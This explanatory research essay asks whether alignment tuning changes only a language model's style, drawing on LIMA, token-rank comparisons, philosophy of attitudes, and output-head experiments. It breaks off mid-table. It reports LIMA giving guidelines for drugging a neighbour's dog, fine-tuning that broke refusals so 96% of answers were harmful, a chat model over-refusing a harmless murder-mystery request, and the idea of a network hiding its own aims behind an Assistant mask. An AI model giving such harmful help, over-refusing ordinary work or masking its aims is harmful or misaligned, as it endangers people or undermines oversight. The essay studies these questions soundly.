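# Does alignment tuning change only a language model's style? Evidence from token distributions and from model internals

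## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis claim, and what would count as a change of attitude?

Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. They first train a model to predict a very large body of text, then train it on a much smaller body of material to act as a helpful assistant. The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in 2023 by researchers at Meta AI and three universities, holds that nearly all of the model's knowledge and abilities come from the first stage, and that the second mostly teaches it a way of answering. The dispute over this hypothesis matters because developers also use the second stage to try to give a model its honesty, its refusals and its values. If that stage changes only the manner of an answer, those traits either come from the first stage or are more superficial than they appear.

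### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write an answer, the software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

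A language model computes the distribution from the text in a series of steps called layers. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer revises that vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the vectors. They normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations change with the text. A researcher can therefore study what training did to a model by comparing its output distributions or its activations.

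Pre-training sets the model's weights. The training program gives the model the beginning of a passage and shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually follows would get a higher probability next time. This lowers the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. When asked a question, it may repeat the question, add more questions of the same kind or answer clumsily, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*.

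Alignment tuning turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Preference tuning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the same request, people rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. Developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use it in place of the human raters. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) skip the second model and train on pairs of better and worse answers. The result is a tuned model, which papers also call an aligned, chat, instruct or post-trained model.

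### The LIMA experiment

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) stated the hypothesis in *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"). They wrote that a model gets its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A subdistribution is a slice of all the text that the model has learned to continue. In ordinary text, for example, a question can come before a forum reply, a joke, more exam questions or an encyclopedia entry. On this view, tuning makes one such slice the default. Zhou and colleagues drew a testable prediction from this, that a rather small set of examples should be enough if tuning mostly teaches style.

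They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 requests with answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, and did no preference tuning. Four hundred of the pairs came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests and uniform answers, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and wrote their own answers in the tone of a helpful assistant.

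Each model answered 300 new requests once. Crowd workers compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or called a tie, and GPT-4 then did the same, with similar results. The workers found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of requests, as Claude's on 46% and as that of Google's Bard on 58%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference tuning, the figure was 65%. These were the systems of April 2023, each built on a different base model, so the comparisons mix the effect of tuning with that of pre-training. The comparison with Alpaca 65B separates the two better, because Zhou and colleagues made it from the same LLaMa model as LIMA, with 52,000 examples. The workers preferred LIMA's answers to Alpaca's more often than the reverse.

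Further trials supported the same conclusion. Training a smaller LLaMa model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its helpfulness, as rated by ChatGPT, but better answers and more varied requests did. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following the request within three exchanges. Tuning the base model afresh with 30 dialogues added to those examples raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. It is unlikely that 30 dialogues taught the model to converse from nothing.

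The paper's short passage on safety is its most telling evidence about attitudes. Thirteen of the 1,000 training requests were toxic or malevolent to some degree, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that refused them wholly or in part. On 30 sensitive test requests, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse where the intent was implicit. One user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and planned to slip something into its food. LIMA named a drug, described its side effects and gave guidelines for administering it. The answer was as even and well organised as the training examples, but it lacked the refusal that some of them contained. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained without the thirteen refusals, so it is unclear whether those refusals account for the 80%. Still, the case suggests that a model can write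 in the manner of an assistant without having an assistant's judgment about what to help with.

### Three claims under one word

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis often talk past each other. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the lack of exact definitions for "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats". Some supporters call tuning superficial because it needs little data, others because it can work by changing few parameters, and others because a good prompt can do the job without changing the weights. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a great deal of tuning, which it should not do if the ability was there from the start. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose to settle the matter by measuring the length of the shortest program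 that gets a given performance out of a model.

For questions about attitudes, it is more useful to separate three claims that the word "superficial" combines. The claim about origin is that the abilities were already in the base model. The claim about size is that the change is small in data, parameters or tokens. The claim about style is that tuning changes how the model answers but not what it answers.

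An invented example shows that each can hold without the others. A clinic wants to tune a base model to answer patients' questions. The model was trained on medical handbooks and on forums where people share home remedies.

Suppose the clinic trains on a million badly chosen examples, which alter most of the weights, and the resulting model recommends antibiotics for colds. The base model could already write such advice when continuing a forum thread, so the origin claim is true, but the change was large and it affected the advice. If the clinic instead uses twenty examples to add the dose of a drug that came onto the market after pre-training ended, the change is small, affecting one number in one kind of answer, but the knowledge is new and isn't a matter of style. Or the clinic may invent a shorthand that appears nowhere in the pre-training text and need many examples before the model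 writes it fluently. Nearly every token of the answers is then different and the skill is new, but the advice stays the same, so only the style claim holds.

The LIMA results directly support the size claim, at least for data. They support the origin claim by inference, since 750,000 tokens seem far too few to teach a model all it knows about recipes, parenting and alternate history. That inference is good for broad skills but weaker for single facts or dispositions, as the clinic's twenty examples show. The results provide very little evidence about the style claim, because the crowd workers judged which whole answer was better, and the training set taught both format and decisions about content, including the thirteen refusals.

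The wording of the hypothesis also poses a difficulty, because formats in pre-training text usually come with particular judgments. A medical handbook differs from a home-cure forum in layout and tone, and just as much in what it presents as true and what it warns against. A model that learns to continue in the handbook's format may also adopt its judgments. Much then depends on what a researcher counts as style. Lin and colleagues, who compared the token choices of base and tuned models, count safety disclaimers among the "stylistic" tokens and discuss words of refusal such as "sorry" under the same heading. But a refusal determines whether the user gets help, so calling it style assumes an answer to the question of whether tuning changed anything deeper.

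### What an attitude is

Philosophers use "attitude" for states such as belief, desire and intention. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the standard analysis, in which a propositional attitude has a content, which is a proposition such as *it will rain today*, and a relation to that content, such as believing it, wanting it, fearing it, supposing it for the sake of argument or giving it a probability of one in four. Both parts matter for predicting what a system will do. A model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A model that represents some group as often denied loans may hold this as a description of the world or as a goal.

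Style has no content of this sort, so a curt tone cannot be true, false or fulfilled. Attitudes also combine to produce behaviour. For example, a wish to keep dry and a belief that umbrellas keep people dry together lead someone to take an umbrella. Style and attitude vary independently. A refusal can be brusque or apologetic, and an apologetic opening can lead into a refusal or full compliance. An attitude also differs from the stance of a single answer, which may come from the phrasing of the question. An attitude would explain the stances of many answers.

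Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from stored ones. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he suggests, active attitudes would lie in the activations and stored ones in the weights. Alignment tuning changes weights, so any resulting change of attitude would mainly be in stored attitudes. Most methods for looking inside a model measure activations, so a researcher has to infer stored attitudes from activations across many texts.

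### Three accounts of having one

On dispositional accounts, having an attitude means being ready to act and react in a certain pattern. Chalmers cites a classic principle that, roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The pattern must be stable, but the internal machinery behind it does not matter. Whether language models have such stable patterns is an open question. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, treat action dispositions separately from mental representations and conclude that the data are not decisive.

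Representational accounts also require a state inside the system that stands for the proposition. Theories of what such a state represents rely mainly on two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents cats if it tends to occur when cats are present, and under the use principle, if it drives further processing and behaviour related to cats. Herrmann and Levinstein turn these principles into four standards for a belief-like state in a language model, which a state can meet to varying degrees. The state should be accurate on matters where one expects the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that rewording or negating a sentence has the proper effect. It should be uniform, so that the same way of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Finally, the model must use the state to produce its output.

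Interpretationists hold that to have an attitude is to be ascribed it by the best overall interpretation. In 1974, David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how one could work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had set a similar task with Karl's behaviour as the only evidence, and Daniel Dennett later developed a related view. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this approach to a model that introduces the name "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. The hypothesis that the model intends the two names to be equivalent explains both what it wrote and how it would answer further questions about Marion Starlight.

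Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show what a language model believes. Researchers can test a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, but a model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. However, researchers can read every activation in a model, alter any of them and restart the model repeatedly from the same state, which they cannot do with a person. Coding assistants that pursue a task over many steps now provide more behaviour to interpret than the text predictors Herrmann and Levinstein considered in 2024, but their argument for looking inside the model does not depend on behaviour being scarce.

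In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) argues that the word "belief" is most naturally used to make sense of embodied creatures, which find things out by interacting with the world. He urges caution in applying it to simple chat systems, though he thinks less caution is needed as developers add abilities such as vision. Chalmers avoids much of this problem with what he calls generalised attitudes. In this sense, even a thermostat has a kind of model (it is now 60 degrees) and a kind of goal (it should be 70), whether or not it has a mind. This thin sense is enough for deciding whether tuning is superficial, because we can ask whether tuning changes the states that explain a model's behaviour over many contexts without deciding whether the model is conscious.

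### Four tests

The three accounts differ on what an attitude is, but they require much of the same evidence. We can draw four tests from them.

1. The wording test: the state shows itself when the same matter comes up in different words and settings.
2. The style test: the state survives a change in the manner of the answer.
3. The intervention test: altering the state inside the model changes behaviour in the way that the attitude would predict.
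4. The coherence test: the state fits with the model's other states, so that what follows from it shows up as well.

Prominent attempts to find beliefs in models have failed the wording test. Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate program trained to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

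For the style test, one can ask for the answer in a single word, in verse or in the voice of a bureaucrat, and check whether the position stays the same. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describe a case that shows why this test is needed. They asked the model Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model confirmed the sum in its reasoning text, but opened its reply with "No" and called the sum incorrect before correcting itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. Anyone who recorded only the first word would have mistaken this habit for a false belief about addition.

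The third test is needed because correlations between internal states and a subject are easy to find. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could identify from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. The researchers then changed the activations that encoded a black piece on one square to encode a white one, and the network's moves suited the altered board. This kind of evidence is strong because it shows that the state affects the network's moves. It is harder to get for beliefs in a general-purpose model because a belief has no single proper effect. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both use a true belief, but they would write different things.

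A state can pass the intervention test and still be too incoherent to count as a belief. In another case that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit affected more than a single phrase, since the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which nobody had trained it to do. But given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower.

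None of the tests gives a plain yes or no, and a purely dispositional account doesn't need the third. To find a change of attitude, one has to apply the tests to both the base model and the tuned model and find that a state passes in only one of them, or passes in both but with different content. If the tuned model merely sounded more careful, the results would be the same for both models.

### The model and the persona

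This kind of comparison is complicated because a base model produces text in many voices. It can continue a speech by a socialist and then one by a libertarian, and it would be odd to attribute both sets of opinions to one believer. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story that a base model continued, in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly been pursuing himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants. Those beliefs and desires belong to the characters rather than the model, just as a fictional murderer's motives are not the novelist's.

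Under what they call the persona selection model, an AI assistant is another case of the same thing. Developers give the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. A shorter summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* calls this pure role-play before tuning. Tuning then refines the character's traits, opinions and goals, and the user still talks to the character. The authors think it is sensible to ascribe beliefs and values to the Assistant but risky to ascribe them to the network. They don't claim the idea is original, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

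Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that the partner in a conversation is a "quasi-agent" tied to that conversation's memory, not the abstract model or the hardware it runs on. He uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) takes an interpretationist view and places the characters in the exchange between user and model. It rejects the assumption, which it attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, that if a character has a mind, that mind lies inside the network.

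Safety researchers care most about whether anything besides the Assistant character has aims. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. In the other, the network is like an operating system that runs the character as a simulation and has no aims beyond running it well. If the first view were right, even a thorough change in the Assistant's attitudes might leave the network's own, more important attitudes unchanged.

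The wording test can help separate the two levels if researchers run it on a wider range of texts. A state belongs to the persona if it appears only in the Assistant's lines and disappears when the same network writes a villain's speech or a news report. One that appears whoever is speaking is a better candidate for an attitude of the model. For example, models have miscounted the letter R in "strawberry", and Marks and colleagues think the likely cause is that the network itself lacks this knowledge. If so, no character it writes would reliably get the count right. A refusal to help with a poisoning seems to belong to the persona, since the same network may well write a poisoner's dialogue in a novel.

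So the hypothesis may be true of the network but not of the Assistant. Tuning could leave a model's knowledge and the range of characters it can play almost unchanged from pre-training, yet still determine which character answers by default, along with that character's beliefs about the world and its limits on what it will help with. This would be a considerable change for someone who asks the model for advice.

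## Where do the word choices of base and tuned models differ?

If tuning mainly selects a style, a base model and the assistant made from it should agree on most of the words in an answer and disagree on those that set its style. Lin and colleagues tested this by giving both models the same text and comparing what each would write next. Much of the later token-level work on the hypothesis uses their method or a variant.

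### One answer, two models

The tuned model first answers a request, such as "Who created the Superman cartoon character?", by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. For each token in the finished answer, the researchers then give the base model the request and the part of the answer before that token. They record the base model's probabilities for the next token without having it generate any text.

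At each position, the researchers rank the base model's possible tokens by probability and find the base rank, which is the rank of the token that the tuned model wrote. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, meaning both models put the same token first. It is marginal if the base rank is 2 or 3, where the base model would still have a fair chance of producing the token under random sampling. It is shifted if the base rank is greater than 3.

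In the Superman example, the tuned model describes Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", it gives "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gives "writers" 58%, the word fragment "cre" 16% and "artists" 13%. Because "artists" ranks third in the base model, the position is marginal. Either word begins a true description, so the difference in probabilities doesn't suggest a different belief about Superman.

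### Rank and divergence can disagree

Base rank depends on the place of a single token and ignores the rest of the distribution. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If P is the tuned model's next-token distribution and Q the base model's at the same position, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln( P(v) / Q(v) ),

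where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. It grows when the tuned model puts a lot of probability on tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

In this example with invented probabilities, one user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and another asks for ways to save water. Suppose that only the tokens in the table can come first in each answer.

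| Request | First token | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | No | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| | Yes | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| | It | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Saving water | Here | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| | These | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | Some | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | There | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | Many | 0.18 | 0.19 |

For the medicines question, both models rank "No" first, so the position is unshifted, but the KL divergence is 0.91. For the water question, the tuned model's "Here" ranks fifth in the base model, so the position is shifted, although the KL divergence is only 0.005. The medicines result matters far more for studying attitudes, because with random sampling the base model would answer "Yes" to about a third of users and the tuned model to almost none. Tuning has turned a nearly even choice into a firm answer, and base rank does not show this change.

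Sharpening of this kind seems to be common. *LLM Probability Concentration* estimates the effective number of plausible next steps as a model writes, and reports that alignment tuning cuts this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 to 1.2. Some of the reduction must come from wording alone, since a model that always opens with "Here" is also more predictable. But counting unshifted positions can't distinguish predictable wording from greater confidence about the facts.

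### Results for Llama-2 and Mistral

Lin and colleagues used 800 ordinary requests and 200 from collections meant to provoke harmful answers. They compared three pairs of base and tuned models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2-Chat had undergone preference tuning, while Vicuna (also built on Llama-2) and Mistral-Instruct had undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

Between Llama-2 and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted, so 92.2% were within the base model's top three. The paper gives the shifted share across the three pairs as 5–7% in its results section but 5–8% in its conclusion, and only the second range includes the 7.8%. The mismatch could come from averaging the shares of individual answers, which gives short answers more weight than pooling all the tokens would. It makes little difference to the argument, but 5–8%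 is the safer range to quote.

The cut-off at rank 3 matters more. With greedy decoding, the base model would have chosen a different token at 22.3% of positions. Tuning therefore appears to affect either 8% or 22% of an answer, depending on whether the marginal positions are counted. Ranks alone are not enough to decide this, because a second-ranked token can have a probability of 1%, while the fifth-ranked "Here" in the invented example has 18%.

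The differences are largest at the start of an answer. Further along, the KL divergence falls and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rises, in places to nearly 1. The average base rank drops below 5 soon after the fifth token. This is probably because the base model can follow the form the answer has already taken. However, these averages are calculated at each absolute token position, so those for late positions include only the longer answers. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies base rank to models trained for reasoning, warns that absolute positions can mislead for this reason and divides each answer into 100 equal parts instead.

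The shifted tokens include many that open an answer or give it a friendly tone, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "glad". Others introduce a list ("Here", "including", "1") or a closing reminder ("Rem", the first piece of "Remember"). Still others appear in warnings and refusals, including "However", "Instead", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog". In all three pairs, "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To" were often shifted. Words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and its choices matched most of the words that followed about the dog's weight and length.

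Lin and colleagues concluded from this that the knowledge in the answers comes from pre-training, and they designed a prompt that makes a base model answer in a similar way without tuning. The evidence that the knowledge comes from pre-training is good, at least where nothing earlier in the answer reveals the fact in question. The evidence about attitudes is much weaker, because of how the method sets up and counts its comparisons.

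### The base model continues an answer it did not start

The base model predicts each token from the text that the tuned model has written so far. Suppose a user asks for help in hurting someone and the tuned model begins "I cannot". The base model might have begun with "First", but given "I cannot", it assigns a high probability to "help" and then to "with". The count then shows one or two shifted positions followed by dozens of unshifted ones, although the two models would have responded to the request in opposite ways.

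Comparing two models on a shared opening can hide large differences between the answers they write on their own. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2 7B and its chat version each answer 100 harmful questions from AdvBench, and a GPT model graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The base model's answers got the worst grade on 66% of the questions, and the chat model's on none. Yet when the same two models were compared on a shared opening, the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three for 92.2% of tokens.

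Because both models continue the same opening, the comparison also misses some texts. If tuning stops a model from recommending a quack cure, the method may record one shifted token where the base model would have named the cure, but it never counts the paragraph of bad advice that would have followed. High agreement therefore shows that the base model can continue a text the same way once the decisive choices have been made. Agreement is stronger evidence of shared belief when the preceding text leaves the answer open, as may be true of "Chihuahua" but not of "Shuster" after "Jerry Siegel and Joe".

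In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) came closer to testing the base model on its own text. They let a large base model write but inserted a word from a small tuned model whenever the probability of the base model's top token fell below a fixed threshold. About 10% of the output came from the small model. On eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, this raised the average score of Llama-2 70B from 33.8 to 57.9, compared with 56.7 for its official chat version. Gemma-2 27B rose from 12.4 to 70.3, compared with 74.4 for its tuned version.

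So a few words in the right places bring out abilities even when the base model writes most of the answer itself, which strengthens the claim that these abilities come from the base model. Fei and colleagues say they use "alignment" mostly to mean following instructions, not conforming to human values. The nudged models also did about as well as tuned ones on safety prompts, but the decision to refuse presumably came from the small tuned model's words.

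### Every token counts the same

Many tokens are only parts of words or numbers. In the Superman answer, "cartoon" becomes "cart" and "oon", "Siegel" becomes "Sie" and "gel", and 1938 becomes four separate digits. After "Sie", any competent model will continue with "gel". Such tokens raise the share of unshifted positions without showing that the base and tuned models agree on word choice, because the model chose the word one token earlier.

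Other tokens decide whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues give the example of a school problem about a bakery bill, where the tuned model correctly adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $694. Given the same sum, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6 as the first digit of the total. Yet this token has the same weight in the count as one that opens a sentence with "To" instead of a heading mark. The same would hold for a "not" in a medical warning or the number in a dose.

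The model's stances could therefore have changed a lot even if only a low percentage of tokens shifted. A better measure would replace the tuned model's token with the base model's choice at each shifted position, let the answer continue from there, and check whether its stance stays the same. Lin and colleagues instead judged the shifts by which words appeared often.

### Refusals under the heading of style

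Lin and colleagues count "cannot" and "sorry" as style, but they also write that models learn such words to avoid producing harmful or inaccurate information, which is a purpose rather than a manner of writing. A list of words also leaves out their context. "I cannot assist with that" is a refusal, while "you cannot return the item" gives information about a shop. If refusal words were not counted as style, the finding would be that tuning mostly changes how a model answers and whether it answers at all. That would still be compatible with the claim about origin, but not with the claim that tuning changes only style.

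In tests by Chen and colleagues, training base models on an assistant's way of answering did not reliably teach them to refuse harmful questions. The models were fine-tuned in the manner of LIMA, the experiment with 1,000 assistant-style examples. After this training, the share of answers to harmful questions that received the worst grade rose from 66% to 84% for Llama-2 7B and barely changed for Llama-2 13B, from 80% to 82%. The share fell from 92% to 68% for Mistral and from 29% to 17% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by Alibaba, but the official tuned versions of these two models had shares of only 6% and 0%.

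The comparison is also flawed because the two models received different prompts, which affects refusal words in particular. The tuned Llama-2 model received its official template, including a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it to be safe and avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content. The base model received only the question under a plain heading. Some of the shift at "cannot" may come from the system prompt rather than from tuning's changes to the weights. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give both models the same instructions.

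### What a change to the last step can do

Lin and colleagues judged tuning to be superficial based on the kinds of words that changed. Chen and colleagues instead limited which part of the base model could change and measured how much of the effect of tuning they could still reproduce.

The model's layers turn the text x into a final vector, h = f(x). The output head, a matrix W, then turns this vector into one score per token, Wh, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Unlike the layers, the head only takes weighted sums of the vector's numbers.

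1. Freeze all the layers of the base model.
2. Add a trainable matrix ΔW to the head, so that the scores become (W + ΔW)h.
3. Run the tuned model on the same text and adjust ΔW to make the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions as small as possible, summed over all positions.
4. Let the altered base model write its own answers to new questions, and score them.

Chen and colleagues call whatever ΔW learns this way superficial knowledge. They trained ΔW to copy the tuned model instead of training it on reference answers, so that it would contain nothing the tuned model had not learned. In the last step, the altered model starts its own answers, so the shared opening does not distort the scores.

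They used school maths problems (GSM), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), harmful questions from AdvBench and a test of toxic language. The table shows how much of the official tuned model's gain over the base model the new head recovered, calculated from their scores. A value of 100% means the new head did as well as the tuned model.

| Base model | School maths | True and informative answers | Fewer harmful answers |
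|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-2 13B | 62% | 67% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 3B | 38% | 74% | 100% |

The toxicity score fell to zero in every case, as it did with full tuning. The paper's averages of 58% for maths and 78% for truthfulness cover only the Llama-2 models, and the maths figures for Mistral and Qwen are clearly lower. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. Truthfulness and harm were tested with only 100 questions each, so small differences in those columns mean little.

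In the bakery problem, the original base model added the three prices per dozen without multiplying them by the number of dozens bought. With the new head, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price correctly, but added the results up to $894 instead of $694. In another problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model with the new head set out its working neatly but multiplied by three only once, so it got 180 metres instead of 540. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the tuned model's better ability to reason and to combine information from the context.

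In the first ten or so tokens, where base and tuned models differ most, the new head brought the KL divergence close to zero, but it did less well further on. So the large early differences are easy to copy, while the smaller later ones depend on changes inside the layers. Tuning may therefore still change something of substance later in an answer, even though token shifts fade there.

### Is refusal superficial, then?

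Nearly all of the change from tuning is superficial in the sense used by Chen and colleagues, because changing the last step was enough to remove the harmful answers. But their definition is based on where in the network a change takes place, so a superficial change can still reverse what the model does. For example, a head that swapped the scores for "Yes" and "No" would count as superficial knowledge, but it would turn many of the model's answers into their opposites.

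The result suggests that the base model's final vector may already differ between harmful and ordinary questions, and that tuning connects this difference to a refusal. The truthfulness score counts only answers that are both true and informative, so a model that refused everything would fail it. If a single head both refuses harmful questions and answers ordinary ones, it must distinguish them using that vector alone, so the difference must exist before any tuning. That would fit the claim about origin well.

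Studies of activations would have to determine whether the difference amounts to a representation of harm. Harmful questions also differ from maths problems in topic and vocabulary, and AdvBench contains no harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Even the tuned models may handle such questions badly. Lin and colleagues describe how the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery.

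Chen and colleagues also replaced the final vector with the scores of the base model's most likely next tokens, which contain even less information. A linear map from these scores, trained on the 7B models, also worked on the 13B base model and cut its harmful answers from 80% to zero. They then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on a dataset that had no openly harmful content but that earlier researchers had found to break refusals. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. Attaching the map brought them down to 8%, and the score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point.

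An attitude should be fairly stable, so a disposition that vanishes this easily looks more like an adjustable setting than a firmly held value. But people also lose convictions under pressure, and we can't infer what a state was while it lasted from how quickly training removed it.

### Later models

These experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. Several later papers applied similar measures, but often for other purposes, so they test parts of the pattern without repeating the original comparison.

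Fei and colleagues applied the same cut-off at rank 3 to larger Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo models and found that base models are unsure where tuned models differ from them. On maths problems, when Llama-2 70B gave its top token a probability below 10%, the chat model preferred another token more than 90% of the time. Positions where the top token had a probability below 50% made up 11% of the text but included over 80% of the shifted positions. Tuning therefore seems mostly to settle choices that the base model was unsure about. The remaining shifts, where tuning overrode a fairly confident base model, would be a good place to look for changed beliefs.

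*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) finds that disagreement between the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 also declines as the answer goes on and stays low, although the paper argues that reasoning ability is less superficial than earlier work suggested. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) counts the tokens that the base version of Llama-3 gives a higher probability than the tuned version does. It finds more of these tokens for harmful prompts than for ordinary ones, and they are spread over the whole vocabulary rather than limited to harmful words.

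That result is hard to interpret. When a tuned model concentrates its probability on one word, it leaves less for the others, so this sharpening alone will raise the count. The paper also compares a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 tuned model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and DeepSeek models on worked solutions derived from computer programs to improve their reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, the closest match to the 77.7% and 7.8% for Llama-2 and its chat version. Reinforcement learning for reasoning shifted only 0.2%. At least one of the starting models had already been tuned on another model's reasoning, so this is not a comparison of a base model with an assistant. Still, it shows that training aimed at a skill can produce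 almost the same percentages as training aimed at making an assistant.

*ADEPT* (2025) provides an even more useful control. It continues the pre-training of Qwen3 and Llama-3 base models on specialist text to add knowledge of medicine and mathematics. Ordinary training of all the weights shifted 5.61% of tokens in medicine and 4.37% in mathematics. The paper's own method, which adds a few layers and trains mainly those, shifted only 2.18% and 1.24%. Training meant to add knowledge thus shifted no more tokens than alignment tuning did in 2023, so a shift of 5–8% is not enough to show that a model learned only a style.

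## Can a prompt alone make a base model act like a tuned one?

The token counts compare two models on text that only one of them wrote. Prompting tests the hypothesis more directly. In a method called in-context alignment, researchers leave the base model's weights unchanged, put instructions and examples before a request, and see how closely the model's responses resemble an assistant's. If a page of text can make the base model act like a tuned one, the base model must already have the abilities that the assistant uses.

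### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt for this purpose called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). It has 1,011 tokens, or 671 words, and stays the same for every request. It opens with a system prompt that describes a helpful, respectful and honest AI assistant, which should give well-structured answers in an engaging tone, must avoid false or harmful content, and may decline to answer on controversial topics. Three example requests with answers follow, and the user's request is added at the end. The base model then continues the document, most naturally with another answer.

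The three requests are for common types of renewable energy, ways a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Lin and colleagues "restyled" the answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with a greeting, numbered points where they fit, and a friendly close. A plain list such as "Solar energy, wind energy" would answer the first request correctly, but people tend to like that kind of answer less. The answer to the torture request expresses sympathy, refuses, suggests talking to someone trusted or going to the authorities, and warns that violence has serious consequences.

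Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on the same 1,000 requests as in their token comparison. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary requests for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 provocative ones for safety, all on a scale of 1 to 5. When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the GPT judgments 87.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tried three simpler prompts: bare headings that mark the request and the answer, a few examples with plain answers, and examples similar to the request, retrieved from a collection of 800,000.

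| Model | Set-up | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
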